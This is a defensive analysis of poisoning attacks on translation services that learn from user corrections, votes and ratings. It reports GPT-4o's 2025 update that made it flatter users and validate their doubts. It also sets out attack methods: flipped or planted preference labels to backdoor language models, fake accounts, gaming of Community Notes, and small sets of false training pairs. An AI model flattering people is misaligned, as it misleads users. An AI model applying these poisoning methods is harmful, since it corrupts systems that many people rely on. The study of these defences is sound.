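Training exaggerated a pattern in the reactions, which made the chatbot say goodbye more often, though nobody had planned this. A group that reacted only to replies with a particular phrase could in principle create such a pattern. Because reactions are so rare, the group would be competing with the 100,000 hearts in the training set, not with the roughly 100 million replies they correspond to at a rate of 0.1%. Han and colleagues did little filtering of this data and kept adversarial examples in it, relying on the safety reward to prevent harm. That reward might not catch a false translation, because a false translation can be polite.

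In a larger case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The update made several changes, including adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery, and users' ratings probably made the flattery worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

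OpenAI's tests before release had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. The user trial was poorly suited to catching the problem because it measured, among other things, the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that had gone into training. Meta's researchers similarly recommend using their reward model as one of several checks before release. If a group had manipulated the ratings, the resulting model would score better on a check of this kind.

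OpenAI noticed the flattery within days because it affected conversations of every kind. A change to one name in one language pair would be much harder to notice.

### Research on poisoned preferences

Researchers call false ratings in a training set *preference poisoning*. An attacker can add comparisons or flip existing ones so that the worse output is marked as better. *SAFER* (2025) reports that in earlier experiments, poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to plant a backdoor through DPO, and flipping 0.3% of the labels could manipulate a model if the attacker chose the right ones. Those attackers could see and edit the data, whereas a crowd using a public form can't select other people's votes and flip them.

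Some theoretical results are less alarming. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker may need to add many false comparisons to mislead the training. According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), the effect of a flipped preference on a model is also harder to predict than the effect of a changed numerical reward.

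People can manipulate such a system with their real accounts and without breaking any rule. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that standard training on comparisons from many people works like a Borda count, a voting method that gives an option points for each rival it beats. Voters can gain under this method by ranking their favourite's strongest rival last, even if they think it is second best. The group in the Falklands example does this when it marks a correct translation as "poor". *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) therefore treats collecting ratings as a problem of designing rules that still work when participants try to steer the result.

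As a defence, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization* proposes changing the training method so that a limited number of flipped labels can't move the model far. Developers can also filter out comparisons that look wrong. Both approaches have trouble with a phrase that only the group has rated, because there are no honest ratings to compare with.

A developer can avoid the problem by not training on users' ratings. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that when software scores outputs by fixed rules, there are no preference labels for an outsider to corrupt. Google took a similar approach with TranslateGemma, a publicly released family of translation models. According to the *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), the rewards came from software that estimates translation quality, a language model that marked unnatural wording, and a general reward model reused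 from an earlier Google model. One of the quality estimators had been trained on ratings collected for translation contests. The report mentions no ratings from users of Google Translate.

### Whether translation services do this

TranslateGemma is separate from the models behind Google Translate, so its training doesn't show what Google does with the "good" and "poor" clicks in its feedback panel. Google doesn't mention training in its instructions for the panel, and DeepL's *Privacy Policy* doesn't list ratings among the material that trains its networks. Either company might train its translation models on ratings, but there is no confirmation of this in these documents.

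People can use ChatGPT to translate, and OpenAI has said it uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to train its models. Nobody has reported that coordinated votes changed a ChatGPT translation.

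## Manual review of suggestions before they take effect

A reviewer can do little with a "poor" click, because it looks the same whether the user disliked the translation or was following a group's instructions. A submitted translation is easier to judge, because someone who knows both languages can compare it with the source text and reject it if it is false, whether the company was going to store it or train on it. How many false translations this stops depends mostly on who reviews the submissions and how many of them they see.

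### Approval by the owner of a website

In Microsoft's framework for shared corrections, a website's own administrators approved readers' edits. Microsoft suggested that owners find reviewers among their staff, partners, and readers, or at paid translation companies.

Approval of this kind stops anything the reviewer recognises as false, however many people voted for it. But many owners could not read the languages their sites appeared in. Microsoft raised this problem when it announced its moderation page in 2011. Its solution was to let owners invite people who knew those languages, and to let both owners and invited users approve or hide edits in bulk. On the website, the software highlighted sentences with new suggestions in blue and those with pending rejections in red. These tools save time, but they also let an owner who cannot read Thai approve 200 Thai edits with one click, without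 checking what they say.

According to Wendt, Microsoft paid translation companies to approve edits on its website for programmers where a language or subject area had too few volunteer reviewers. This is the most direct remedy for a shortage of reviewers, but it costs money for every language.

A site owner's decision also protected only that site. Approvals were private, but Microsoft used the edits when it retrained its general system. Wendt mentions no exception for edits that an owner had rejected or never read. If there was none, a false translation could have entered the training data even after every owner who saw it had rejected it. Review protects the other routes only if the company applies the reviewer's decision to them too.

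### Trusted contributors

On the same website, Microsoft immediately published edits from proven volunteers. A *trusted contributor* is a user whose corrections or votes count for more, or skip review, because of a good record or an appointed role. The company checks the person once instead of each submission, which saves most of the review work if a few enthusiasts supply most of the edits.

WordPress, the free software for building websites, relies on appointed editors to review translations. WordPress' *Polyglots Team Badges* explains that any volunteer can suggest a translation, but only an editor can approve one. Editors responsible for a whole language can appoint others for single projects. An outsider would have to win the confidence of existing editors to become one. He could then approve his own group's suggestions and, if he were responsible for a whole language, appoint his friends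 as project editors.

A good record is easier to get. WordPress considered giving translators a badge automatically after a certain number of approved translations, because the team lacked the resources to award badges by hand. That badge is only a profile decoration, but if a translation service let users skip review on the same basis, a group could earn the privilege with little effort. If the service required 200 approved translations and each took 30 seconds, one person would need 100 minutes. Twenty members could qualify in an evening by correctly translating easy phrases, which reviewers would have no grounds to reject, and each member could then publish one false translation without review.

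Some volunteer projects withdraw a validator's status after 90 days without activity, or if the account has no second login step. These rules help against abandoned and stolen accounts, but not against a contributor who planned to abuse the status all along or later decided to. To guard against such contributors, the company can limit the privilege to ordinary phrases and send all proposed changes to the names of countries or parties to another reviewer, whoever submits them.

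### Volunteers who check one another

Google asked volunteers to do much of the checking. eWeek described a drive for languages with little presence on the web, such as Cherokee, Xhosa and Kyrgyz, in which Google wanted people to translate and to "validate, match and rate" what others had supplied. This *peer validation* is a substitute for manual review, because nobody at the company looks at the translation. Companies are most tempted to rely on it for languages that no employee can read.

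Peer validation stops careless work and lone vandals, because other volunteers have no reason to approve nonsense. A group working together can get around it if volunteers choose which translations to check, because its members can find their own false translation and approve it. If the service assigns translations at random, the chance that only members of the group check a particular translation is about gʳ, where g is the group's share of the active validators and r is the number of approvals required.

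If a group makes up 10% of thousands of validators and a translation needs three approvals, the chance that all three come from the group is 0.1%. The group would have to submit about a thousand false translations to get one through, assuming that honest validators reject them all. If a language has only 20 validators and ten belong to the group, the chance rises to about 10.5%, and the group would need only about ten attempts. Google chooses the phrases in its Crowdsource app, which gives some of this protection in languages with many validators and much less in those with few.

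Volunteers who compete for a prize may also be less careful. At its Indian event in December 2015, Google rewarded the most active and accurate contributors, and approving a translation takes less time than working out what is wrong with it.

### What Google has said about its own review

Google has described its volunteers' work in more detail than any checks by its staff. In 2007, it promised Chinese users a "comprehensive" analysis (综合分析) but did not say whether people or software would do it. The FAQ for Translate Community does not promise human review of translations. It does say "we read every report we're receiving from Community contributors", but this is in the answer to a question about how to send in ideas and refers to messages sent through a feedback link.

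According to the "verified" label in search results, other contributors had done the verifying. In *What does the Google Translate shield icon mean?*, a Stack Exchange discussion, users outside Google guessed what the matching icon in Google Translate meant. One took the icon to mean that the translation was solid. A commenter described a second, clickable shield that seemed to work as an upvote, and would have questioned Google's judgement if the label depended on those votes.

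Google's replies after political mistranslations are no more informative. In Lin's 2019 thread about the Hong Kong error, the volunteer who suspected malicious users also wrote that Google's algorithm seemed to have approved the wrong translation, but he did not work for Google. Another participant asked Google to be more careful in "screening/monitoring" malicious contributors. The reply that a Google employee recommended mentions neither suggestions nor screening.

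After the "AIDS" error in 2021, Google sent Global Times several statements, which sunnylin01's copy of the report quotes. None mentions a reviewer. The Communist Youth League branch that had publicised the error told Google to improve its "technical management", but this demand does not show what controls Google already had. In 2022, Global Times complained that Google had never explained the fault, although its own 2021 report had quoted Google's usual explanation about patterns in existing translations.

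In at least one case, Google appears to have left contested wording to users. Jorge Rivas, a journalist at Fusion, objected that Google Translate turned the Spanish *indocumentado* ("undocumented") into "illegal immigrant". According to Latino Rebels, a Google spokesperson told him that the company had no plans to change this and that it was up to users to suggest better translations.

Google does not say in any of these texts that its employees check suggestions before they take effect. It may have had reviewers it never mentioned, perhaps for particular languages or for phrases that users had flagged. Employees are unlikely to have read every contribution, given how many there were.

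### What it would cost to read everything

At Niu's figure of 50 million contributions a year, manual review would take about 417,000 hours a year if each contribution needed 30 seconds. Google would need about 245 employees, each working 1,700 hours a year. At $20 an hour, their wages would total about $8.3 million a year, which a company of Google's size could pay if it thought the suggestions were worth it.

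The true number of reviewers could be smaller. Volunteers could validate translations as well as write them, so the 50 million probably include votes. A reviewer also needs to read identical submissions only once. If the company sent a translation to reviewers only after ten contributions had supported it, they would have a tenth of the work, which would take about 14 people working every day. On the other hand, while 30 seconds is enough to review "good morning", a sentence with a legal term or an unfamiliar name would need longer.

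The total number of suggestions is less of a difficulty than their spread over more than 100 languages. Niu's blog says that 20,000 people contributed over a million Hindi translations at an earlier event in India. Google would have needed about 104 Hindi reviewers to read a million translations in two working weeks, and most of those reviewers would have had little to do afterwards.

Small languages have the opposite problem of too little work for a reviewer. The 52,600 contributions that Fulfulde had received by the time Contribute closed would have taken one person about 11 weeks to review, spread over several years. Google would have had to find, test and keep a Fulfulde reader for a few days' work at a time. With only one reader, nobody else at the company could have told whether the reviews were honest.

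### Map Maker and YouTube captions

Google once sent every public edit to its maps to manual review. Its Map Maker tool let volunteers add roads and places to Google Maps, and software or other users approved many of the edits. In April 2015, people noticed a drawing in the map of Pakistan that showed Google's Android robot urinating on Apple's logo. Google said an established user was responsible. It turned off approval by software and other users worldwide, so reviewers had to check every edit.

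Edits then arrived faster than the reviewers could clear them, and in May Google suspended Map Maker. After one trusted user's prank, Google no longer had a reason to let such users skip review, but it had too few reviewers to manage without their help. When it began to reopen the service that August, it turned to trusted contributors again, recruiting volunteers as regional leads to help check edits. It closed Map Maker in 2017.

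On YouTube, which Google also owns, viewers could translate a video's title, description and subtitles, and the video's creator could approve what they submitted. In July 2020 YouTube announced that it would end this feature on 28 September. According to The Next Web's *YouTube will no longer let viewers help creators with subtitles and captions* (2020), the company said creators and viewers had reported spam, abuse and low-quality submissions. Fewer than 0.001% of channels had published viewers' captions in the previous month, and these captions were shown during less than 0.2% of watch time.

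YouTube presented the low use as a result of the abuse. Creators may also have ignored the feature because approving captions took work, and a creator who needs help with Korean subtitles usually cannot check them. The Next Web reported that captions already published stayed online, so closing the feature did not remove bad captions that creators had let through. YouTube offered recent users of the feature six months of a commercial captioning service instead.

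### Random samples and a better order

Reviewers who cannot read every correction can get a good estimate of overall quality from a random sample. If 8% of a sample of 2,000 German corrections are wrong, then roughly 8% of all German corrections are wrong too. But sampling is a poor way to find a false translation that somebody has planted.

If reviewers read a share f of the submissions, and k submissions are planted, the chance that they read at least one planted submission is about 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. The table applies this formula to Google's 137,000 contributions a day, assuming each takes 30 seconds to review. It compares a single stored correction with 32 false training pairs, the number that Xu and colleagues used to fine-tune a finished translation system.

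| Share reviewed | Reviewers needed each day | Chance of seeing one planted stored correction | Chance of seeing at least one of 32 planted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4 | 1% | 28% |
| 5% | 7 | 5% | 81% |
| 10% | 14 | 10% | 97% |
| 100% | 143 | 100% | 100% |

Many people may have submitted the same stored correction, but once the software has merged the copies, a reviewer has only one entry to find. The last column is less favorable than it looks, because a reviewer who finds and deletes one of the 32 pairs leaves 31 in the training data. To stop the attack, the reviewer has to suspect that the pair belongs to a set and search for the others.

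It makes more sense to choose what to review by expected harm. This is v × d × q, where v is the number of times users will see a translation, d is the harm each time if it is false, and q is the probability that it is false. A reviewer with time for 1,000 checks should check the 1,000 translations with the highest expected harm.

Microsoft used page views to choose which support articles its human translators would translate into Czech. If the use of stored corrections is as uneven as Wendt estimated for those articles, reviewers who check the 2.5% that users see most will cover half of what users see, compared with an average of 2.5% for a random sample of the same size. With 137,000 submissions a day, checking 2.5% takes fewer than four people working eight hours.

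An attacker can still submit a false correction while few people look the phrase up, as with the name of a village before a battle. The company therefore has to update the review order and send an old entry to a reviewer when more people start looking it up. Corrections used as training data need a different order, because a group can put its false name for a country into hundreds of long sentences that no user will ever look up. Reviewers would see the pattern only if the software grouped all the corrections containing that name.

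The factor d stands for sensitivity. Nearly all the political incidents involved the name of a country, party, politician or organisation, and one involved a disease. A list of 5,000 such terms in each of 117 languages would have 585,000 entries. Checking each entry once would take about 4,900 hours, or a year's work for three people. After that, reviewers would have to read only proposed changes to the list. *Daesh* would surely have been on it in 2016, and a reviewer who knew Arabic could have quickly rejected "Saudi Arabia" as its translation.

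### What reviewers let through

Reviewers find it harder to reject a translation that is slanted but not plainly false. "Illegal immigrant" refers to roughly the same people as *indocumentado* but is harsher. In its Crowdsource app, Google tells volunteers to tick translations with the correct meaning and reminds them that a phrase may have many correct translations. A volunteer following these instructions could reasonably approve "illegal immigrant". Stricter instructions would have to say which words for migrants are acceptable, and Google would then be taking a side on a question it may prefer to leave to users.

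With disputed names, the result depends on the reviewer. OECD's *Google Translate Mistranslates Korean Cultural Terms, Causing Controversy* (2026), a machine-written summary of the Korean complaints, counts "Takeshima" as a mistranslation of Dokdo and in the same sentence calls it the Japanese name for the disputed territory. A Japanese reviewer would probably approve it in a Japanese translation, and a Korean reviewer might reject it. Adding reviewers only moves the argument into the review team. Google says on the help page for its notice about disputed language that it cannot always fix such translations. A group that cares about one of these names could get its preferred version approved without deceiving anyone if enough of its members became reviewers.

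Reviewers who read only the translation may also misjudge the original. In a survey on Facebook's moderation rules, Lien and Vishwanath, in *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation*, showed people objectionable and neutral posts in the original Mandarin and in English machine translations. People's judgments of whether a post broke the rules differed significantly between the two versions. The survey was about harmful posts and included no planted translations, but it suggests that a company should not let someone judge a Chinese sentence from its English version. Even bilingual people often disagree, as the annotators of eBay's product titles did.

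Monotony probably makes reviewers less careful too. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each translation reads 960 in an eight-hour day. If one in 10,000 is planted, the reviewer sees one about every ten working days, and the rest are honest suggestions, some of them mistaken. A company can measure how attentive its reviewers are by adding false translations to the queue and counting how many they reject.

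An attacker can also try again after a rejection. If reviewers catch 95% of false translations and judge each one independently, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. One success is enough if the service stores the correction. Assuming independence overstates the attacker's chances when the same reviewer sees the repeated attempts, since someone who sees a phrase for the fifth time in a week should become suspicious, but reviewers won't notice the repetition if each attempt goes to a different person.

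Review with the same error rate protects training data much better. A group would have to submit about 41,000 false pairs to get 2,048 past reviewers who catch 95%, and so many rejected translations of one phrase would be hard to overlook. Fine-tuning on a small set of corrections is still vulnerable, because getting 32 pairs accepted would take only about 640 submissions.

### Repair after a complaint

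Google has repeatedly fixed translations after the public noticed an error. In 2015 it apologised and removed anti-gay slurs from its translations of "gay" after the campaign group All Out started a petition, according to The Mary Sue's *Google Apologizes and Gets Rid of Homophobic Translator Responses*. But Google refused when Rivas complained about "illegal immigrant". Somebody at Google evidently judged both complaints, and the outcome may have depended on how offensive the wording was or how many people had signed a petition.

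Correcting translations after users complain takes few reviewers, because users find the errors, but people can see a false translation before the company fixes it. How many do depends on how often users look up the phrase and how long the error lasts. If users look up a country's name 10,000 times a day and the company corrects it after six hours, 2,500 lookups return the false translation. If users look up a phrase in a small language 20 times a day and the error lasts a year, 7,300 lookups return it. Complaints therefore work best for the famous phrases that journalists write about, and an attacker who wants a lasting effect has reason to choose an obscure one.

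### Text that no reviewer sees

Even perfect review of submitted corrections would not cover the rest of the training data. An attacker whose corrections keep failing review can put the same false translations on a web page and wait for a crawler to collect them.

Reviewers cannot also check all of that training text. The German–English contest system that Xu and colleagues rebuilt had 29.6 million training pairs. Reading them at 30 seconds each would take one person about 145 years of full-time work, and they cover only two languages.

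## Automatic checks on submissions and training data

Software can check millions of sentence pairs that reviewers will never read, and it can stop some corrections before they reach a reviewer. The earliest checks cover only the submitter, and later ones cover the votes, the translations and finally the trained model.

### When a correction arrives

Suppose a service ignores corrections from accounts less than 30 days old and accepts at most 20 a day from each account. The age rule stops somebody who creates 1,000 accounts and attacks the same evening, but not somebody who creates them 30 days ahead. The daily limit stops one account from flooding the training data. It doesn't stop a group from winning a vote, because each member needs to submit only once. It also doesn't protect a small fine-tuning set, since one account could submit 32 false pairs in two days. If each account could submit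 only two corrections a month for any one name, the attacker would need 16 accounts to submit those 32 pairs within a month.

A service can also make accounts more expensive. The social network X requires a verified phone number from people who rate its Community Notes, the short notes that users attach to misleading posts. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that such an account costs about $3 a month, based on cheap prepaid plans, and that casting one vote costs about 5 cents. At those prices, the 1,000 suggestions that Microsoft's executive mentioned after the *Daesh* error would cost about $3,050 if each came from a separate fake account. Stricter identity checks would raise the price further but also exclude honest contributors.

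Software can compare the number of corrections to a phrase with the usual number. If "I'm on my way" normally gets ten a day and then gets 1,000 in an evening, the service can hold them back. It should not reject them outright, because news can also cause bursts of honest corrections. When a country changes its name, thousands of people may submit the same correct translation within hours. A patient group can avoid the volume check by sending its 1,000 submissions at ten a day for 100 days. Identical wording is weak evidence of manipulation in a short correction, since most honest users would replace *Bank* with *Ufer*, but much stronger evidence in a long sentence, which people rarely translate in exactly the same way.

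X also looks for raters whose ratings match unusually often, and it can drop those ratings or recalculate a note's score without them. This works better the more often a group reuses its accounts, so a group that attacks a single phrase only once leaves hardly any pattern to find.

### Giving accurate volunteers more weight

Giving each account one vote weights careless and careful volunteers equally. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a well-known alternative that estimates the right answers and each person's accuracy together.

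Suppose five volunteers have each judged 100 translations as correct or false. The software first takes the majority's answer for every translation. Judged by those answers, Ana and Ben are each right 95% of the time and the other three are each right 60% of the time. On one translation, Ana and Ben say "correct" and the other three say "false", so a majority vote would reject it. But if the volunteers make their mistakes independently, and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds that the translation is correct are (0.95/0.05)² ÷ (0.60/0.40)³, or about 107 to 1. The software therefore changes its answer to "correct", recalculates everyone's accuracy, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. The full model uses probabilities instead of firm answers, and estimates separately how often each volunteer approves false translations and rejects correct ones.

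This lets a few careful people outweigh many careless ones, but it gives a coordinated group the same power if its members have voted honestly until now. Ten members with 95% accuracy contribute odds of 19¹⁰, more than five times the 4²⁰ contributed by 20 honest volunteers with 80% accuracy. The formula treats the ten votes as independent, although the members agreed on their answer beforehand. The calculation starts from the majority's answers, and in a small language the group may be the majority, in which case the software rates the honest volunteers as unreliable. Mixing in translations with known answers helps against that, unless the group answers those correctly.

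Community Notes has a simpler filter that ignores raters if fewer than two thirds of their ratings match the outcome. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published code on simulated ratings, including some from raters who marked down every note they thought helpful. The filter removed most of these raters when they were few, but it stopped working when they reached about 12% of all raters, because by then they were changing the outcomes it compared their ratings with. A group that lies about a single phrase would probably pass such a filter at any size, since nearly all its other votes would be honest.

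### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes does not publish a note just because most raters like it. The note also needs support from people who tend to disagree about other notes. The system models each rating, from 0 for "not helpful" to 1 for "helpful", as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n,

where μ is the average tendency to rate notes as helpful and i_u is how generous rater u is. The values f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a line that usually corresponds to political orientation. The software learns all these values from past ratings. What remains is i_n, the support for the note that shared opinions don't explain, and X normally publishes the note only if i_n is above 0.40.

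For example, suppose equally generous raters are at +0.5 and −0.5 on the line, and μ is 0.17. The software also penalizes large values. With the penalties that Truong and colleagues give, a note that everyone on both sides calls helpful gets an i_n of about 0.72. If only one side rates the note and everyone on that side calls it helpful, i_n is about 0.35 regardless of how many raters there are, because the model attributes much of their support to shared opinions. If an equal number of raters on the other side reject the note, i_n falls to 0.29.

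A translation service could apply the same rule to disputed names, so that a thousand supporters of one side in a conflict could not get their preferred name accepted through numbers alone. But both sides' names might always fail, and the service would then keep showing whatever its model produced.

Selvam and colleagues, four of whom work on Community Notes, found that a group could fake this kind of agreement. In their simulation, one party controlled 100 accounts, and each account rated 100 existing notes in a pattern chosen to give it a particular place on the line. The accounts ended up spread from −0.4 to 0.4. If such accounts then praise the same note, the algorithm counts their ratings as support from different sides.

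The researchers calculated how many extra ratings it would take to get real notes published. Among notes with scores below the median, they could push 7.0% over the threshold with fewer than ten ratings from accounts in that range, and 10.7% if the accounts could take more extreme positions. In the lowest quarter, the figures were 0.5% and 1.0%. No note that the algorithm rated as clearly unhelpful could be raised with so few ratings. The attack therefore works best on middling notes, and in translation it would probably work better for a slanted name than an absurd one. Ten accounts and ten votes would cost about $30.50. These figures cover only the core algorithm, without X's other safeguards.

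X has since added another check, in which it asks a sample of contributors to rate a note, recalculates the score from those ratings alone, and withholds the note if the two scores differ too much. An attacker can't choose which of his accounts X will ask, so if X asked 1% of contributors, he would need about 100 times as many accounts, according to the researchers' cost model. A translation service could do the same by asking randomly chosen speakers of both languages about a proposed correction.

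Raters can also manipulate the system by blocking good notes. In Truong and colleagues' simulations, a coordinated group making up about 20% of raters could suppress every helpful note on one side of the line without affecting the other side. Under less favourable conditions, 5% were enough to suppress nine in ten. The share of targeted notes that got published fell from about 20% to 1%, which a company could notice if it knew where to look. In a translation service, such a group could protect a false stored correction by voting down every attempt to replace it.

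Cross-group voting would be harder to run for translation. It requires many ratings from the same people to identify who usually disagrees, and Google's average volunteer made fewer than 50 contributions a year. The main disagreement might also be unrelated to politics. Among Spanish speakers, it could be over whether to use vocabulary from Spain or Latin America, in which case the software would count a political group with members in both regions as diverse.

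### Filtering sentence pairs

Merging identical pairs does not stop a group that submits one false sentence 32 times with a different date in it each time, so software often removes near-duplicates too. Neither check stops a group that writes 32 different sentences. Language identification removes pairs in which either side is in the wrong language. If Google's "AIDS" case involved a false correction, language identification might have stopped it, because users got the insult by typing Chinese into a box set to English. It is less reliable for single words, and it does not check whether a German sentence is the correct translation.

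Software can check whether a submitted translation matches the meaning of the source by converting each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measuring how similar the two lists are. Models trained on many languages give a sentence and its translation similar embeddings, so an advertising slogan submitted as the translation of "I'm on my way" would get a low score. Another method is *quality estimation*, in which a model uses the source and the translation to predict how a human judge would rate the translation.

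Xu and colleagues used a filter of this general kind on a strict setting when they put false pairs on copies of refugee news pages. The table shows how many pairs passed the whole collection process.

| Length of the English sentence | False pairs | Correct pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 3–10 words | 40.3% | 47.9% |
| 20–30 words | 47.9% | 55.5% |
| 50–97 words | 17.3% | 23.6% |

The process lost more than half of the correct pairs, and a false pair was 83% as likely to get through as a correct one. A stricter setting would probably remove a lot of good data and add little protection.

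### Why one wrong name can score well

Suppose a user submits a German translation of "The minister met the president of Georgia in Vienna on Tuesday" that has Armenia in place of Georgia. The grammar is perfect and every other word is right. Georgia and Armenia also occur in similar texts, so a model may represent them similarly. The wrong country therefore lowers a score for the whole sentence only a little.

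That small difference can be enough to detect an error if the software has a correct translation for comparison. In *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* (2026), a test on English and Greek, the quality-estimation model COMETKiwi scored the correct version above one with a wrong name in 148 of 150 cases. The average difference was 0.113. But a filter usually scores only one translation and accepts it if the score is high enough. If good translations score anywhere from 0.70 to 0.90, a wrong name might lower one from 0.85 to 0.74, which is still higher than many honest but clumsy translations score.

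A correction form has an advantage here because the service can always compare a correction with its own translation. If that translation was right, COMETKiwi would probably score it higher than a correction with a false name. But an attacker can choose a sentence that the service translates badly, fix the mistakes, and change the name at the same time. The correction may then deserve a higher score for everything except the name.

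Other results are less encouraging. *INVAR-Agri* (2026) reports that the best English-to-German system at a 2021 contest in finding critical translation errors reached a correlation of only 0.55 with the right answers, where 1 is perfect. It also reports that a strong quality-estimation model failed to detect removed negations in an adversarial test. By contrast, COMETKiwi picked the correct version over one with a negation error 99% of the time in the Greek study, so results depend heavily on the model and the test setup.

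Developers have tried to remove this weakness through training. *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Amrhein and Sennrich, 2022) used the scoring model COMET to select one of 100 candidate translations for each sentence. The selected translations often had wrong numbers or names. For English to German, they scored 54 out of 100 on how well people's names matched those in a human translation, while a second human translation scored 78. Retraining COMET on planted errors raised the score of the selected translations to 60.

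Separate rules work better for details that software can list. A program can extract the numbers from both sentences and compare them, and *INVAR-Agri* describes such rules as highly precise. They would catch errors that COMETKiwi misses, since it scored the correct version higher only 72% of the time for dates and 89% for numbers. For names, the program needs a dictionary with every acceptable form in both languages, which is easier to compile for countries than for people who became famous recently.

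A service could also have an independent translation model translate the source, then compare the names it produces with those in the submission. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, found some support for this. They gave a translation model a source sentence and a *reference* (a human translation to guide it) in which they had swapped names. The model mostly ignored the false names, but scoring models did not. When only a few names were swapped, the two best of these gave the same machine translation a higher score with the false reference than with the correct one in 38% and 30% of cases. Kim and colleagues conclude that scoring models could learn to check names against the source but have not been trained to do so.

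### Caps and records of origin

A service can limit the influence of corrections without judging whether they are false. For example, it could require that corrections make up at most 5% of the training examples containing a given sensitive term. Xu and colleagues' large system had 6,356 correct examples of "immigrant", so this cap would allow 334 corrections, fewer than the 512 false pairs with which their attack still succeeded less than 1% of the time. The cap has to apply to each term separately, because even 2,048 false pairs made up only 0.007% of the whole training set and would have passed any reasonable limit on corrections overall.

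The same cap would allow two corrections for a village with 50 correct examples. This would stop an attacker, but also stop honest villagers from teaching the system their preferred spelling. A name with no correct examples needs an exception to the cap or a reviewer.

A record of origin shows which account submitted a pair, when, and which models were trained on it. The record does not show whether a pair is false, but once someone finds one false pair, an engineer can use the record to find everything else from the same account, or from accounts created on the same day, and leave it all out of the next training run. The record also shows which released models need checking. If the company drops this information when it mixes corrections with other data, it can only search for the false wording.

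### Defences tested against planted data

Two of the defences in the poisoning studies also limit the influence of untrusted text. Wang and colleagues repeated the trusted parallel data during training so that the English web text, which contained the planted sentences, had less influence. Enough repetition gave partial protection but lowered translation quality by more than 2 BLEU points. They attribute most of the loss to a difference in subject matter, since the trusted data came from talks and the test sentences from news. A service that gave corrections less weight would also lose some of the benefit of honest ones.

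Xu and colleagues tested two defences. Adding correct examples of the targeted phrase forces an attacker to plant more false ones, and fine-tuning on clean data overwrites false translations that a model has already learned. They fine-tuned on about 361,000 sentence pairs from news commentary, with a varying number of correct examples of "immigrant". With eight correct examples, the models still produced "illegal immigrant" in about 3% of test sentences on average, and with more examples the rate fell towards zero. With four or fewer, the models hardly produced the word "immigrant" at all, so the absence of the false phrase did not show that they had been repaired. The repair took a fine-tuning set larger than the models' original training set, which is more work than adding a few sentences.

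The researchers suggest looking for unusual or offensive words near the names of likely targets, though they did not test this. Their results give the idea some support. When they attacked "immigrant" with ten different adjectives, the rarer ones tended to work better, which gives an attacker a reason to choose words that such a search could find. The search would not help when the false translation is an ordinary word, such as "stop" in place of "help". Wang and colleagues doubt that sentiment or grammar checkers could identify planted sentences precisely, especially if the developer does not know the target.

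Research from 2025 and 2026 offers better error detectors, but these have not been tested on planted training data. *INVAR-Agri* trains a language model on planted errors to find discrepancies in farm-machinery manuals. Kim and colleagues combined two existing scores, one calculated with the reference and one without. Taking the lower score reduced one model's failures on swapped names from 38% to 21%, but mostly by ignoring the reference. For names, the gap between the two scores was no better than chance as a warning sign.

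### Tests before and after release

A fixed test checks whether each new model gets the names right when it translates sentences with sensitive names. *ACES* (2022), a collection of test sentences for scoring models, shows how to make such tests harder. In its most difficult examples, the correct translation shares few words with the reference translation, while the false one copies the reference except for a name or number. A program that only counts matching words would therefore choose the false one.

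Each name needs several test sentences. With 2,048 planted pairs, Xu and colleagues' large system produced the false phrase in 53% of test sentences, so one test sentence would miss the attack 47% of the time. If the results were independent, five sentences would miss it about 2% of the time. With half as many planted pairs, the false phrase appeared in 15.6% of sentences, and five sentences would miss it 43% of the time. Tests for negations and opposites also need varied sentences, because Google's "promise" error appeared only with some endings.

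These tests cover only names that someone thought to include. The company can also run the old and new models on the same million common requests and compare their translations. The two models will word many sentences differently, so the comparison should look for changed names, numbers and negations. This can reveal a change to a name that the tests omit, but not an error that both models share.

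User corrections should not supply the reference translations for release tests. Kim and colleagues ranked nine translation systems twice, once against correct references and once against references with swapped names. Up to 8 of the 36 pairs of systems changed order with the simplest scoring method, and up to 3 did with the two best models for scoring translations. If a group's corrections became references, a model that had learned the group's false name could score higher than one that had not.

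Stored corrections can change between releases, so the service has to repeat its tests on the public site, perhaps every hour. It can also block some results automatically. One rule could withhold any translation that names a country the source does not mention. This rule would have blocked "Saudi Arabia" as a translation of *Daesh*. It would also block correct translations of sentences that call a country by a nickname, so the service needs a list of exceptions.

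### Removing a false translation

Deleting a stored correction takes effect at the next request. A false translation that the model has learned has no entry to delete, because training spreads its effect over many internal values that the model also uses for other words.

The quickest remedy is a patch that replaces or blocks the output for particular texts. This leaves other wordings wrong, as users found when Google had corrected "China breaks promise" but not "China breaks its promise". A company can also return to an earlier model if it has kept one ready, but it then loses the new model's other improvements, and the older model may have learned from the same false corrections. A permanent repair requires fine-tuning on correct examples or training a new model without the false pairs. If the company does not remove those pairs from its collection, the next model may learn the error again.

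### What remains for reviewers

A detector that makes too many mistakes to reject corrections can still select which ones reviewers read. Suppose 14 of Google's 137,000 contributions a day were planted, and a detector flagged 90% of planted contributions and 5% of honest ones. It would send about 6,860 to reviewers. At 30 seconds each, seven people could read them in a day, while reading all 137,000 would take 143 people. About one in 545 of the flagged contributions would be planted, compared with one in 10,000 of all contributions, which should also help reviewers stay alert.

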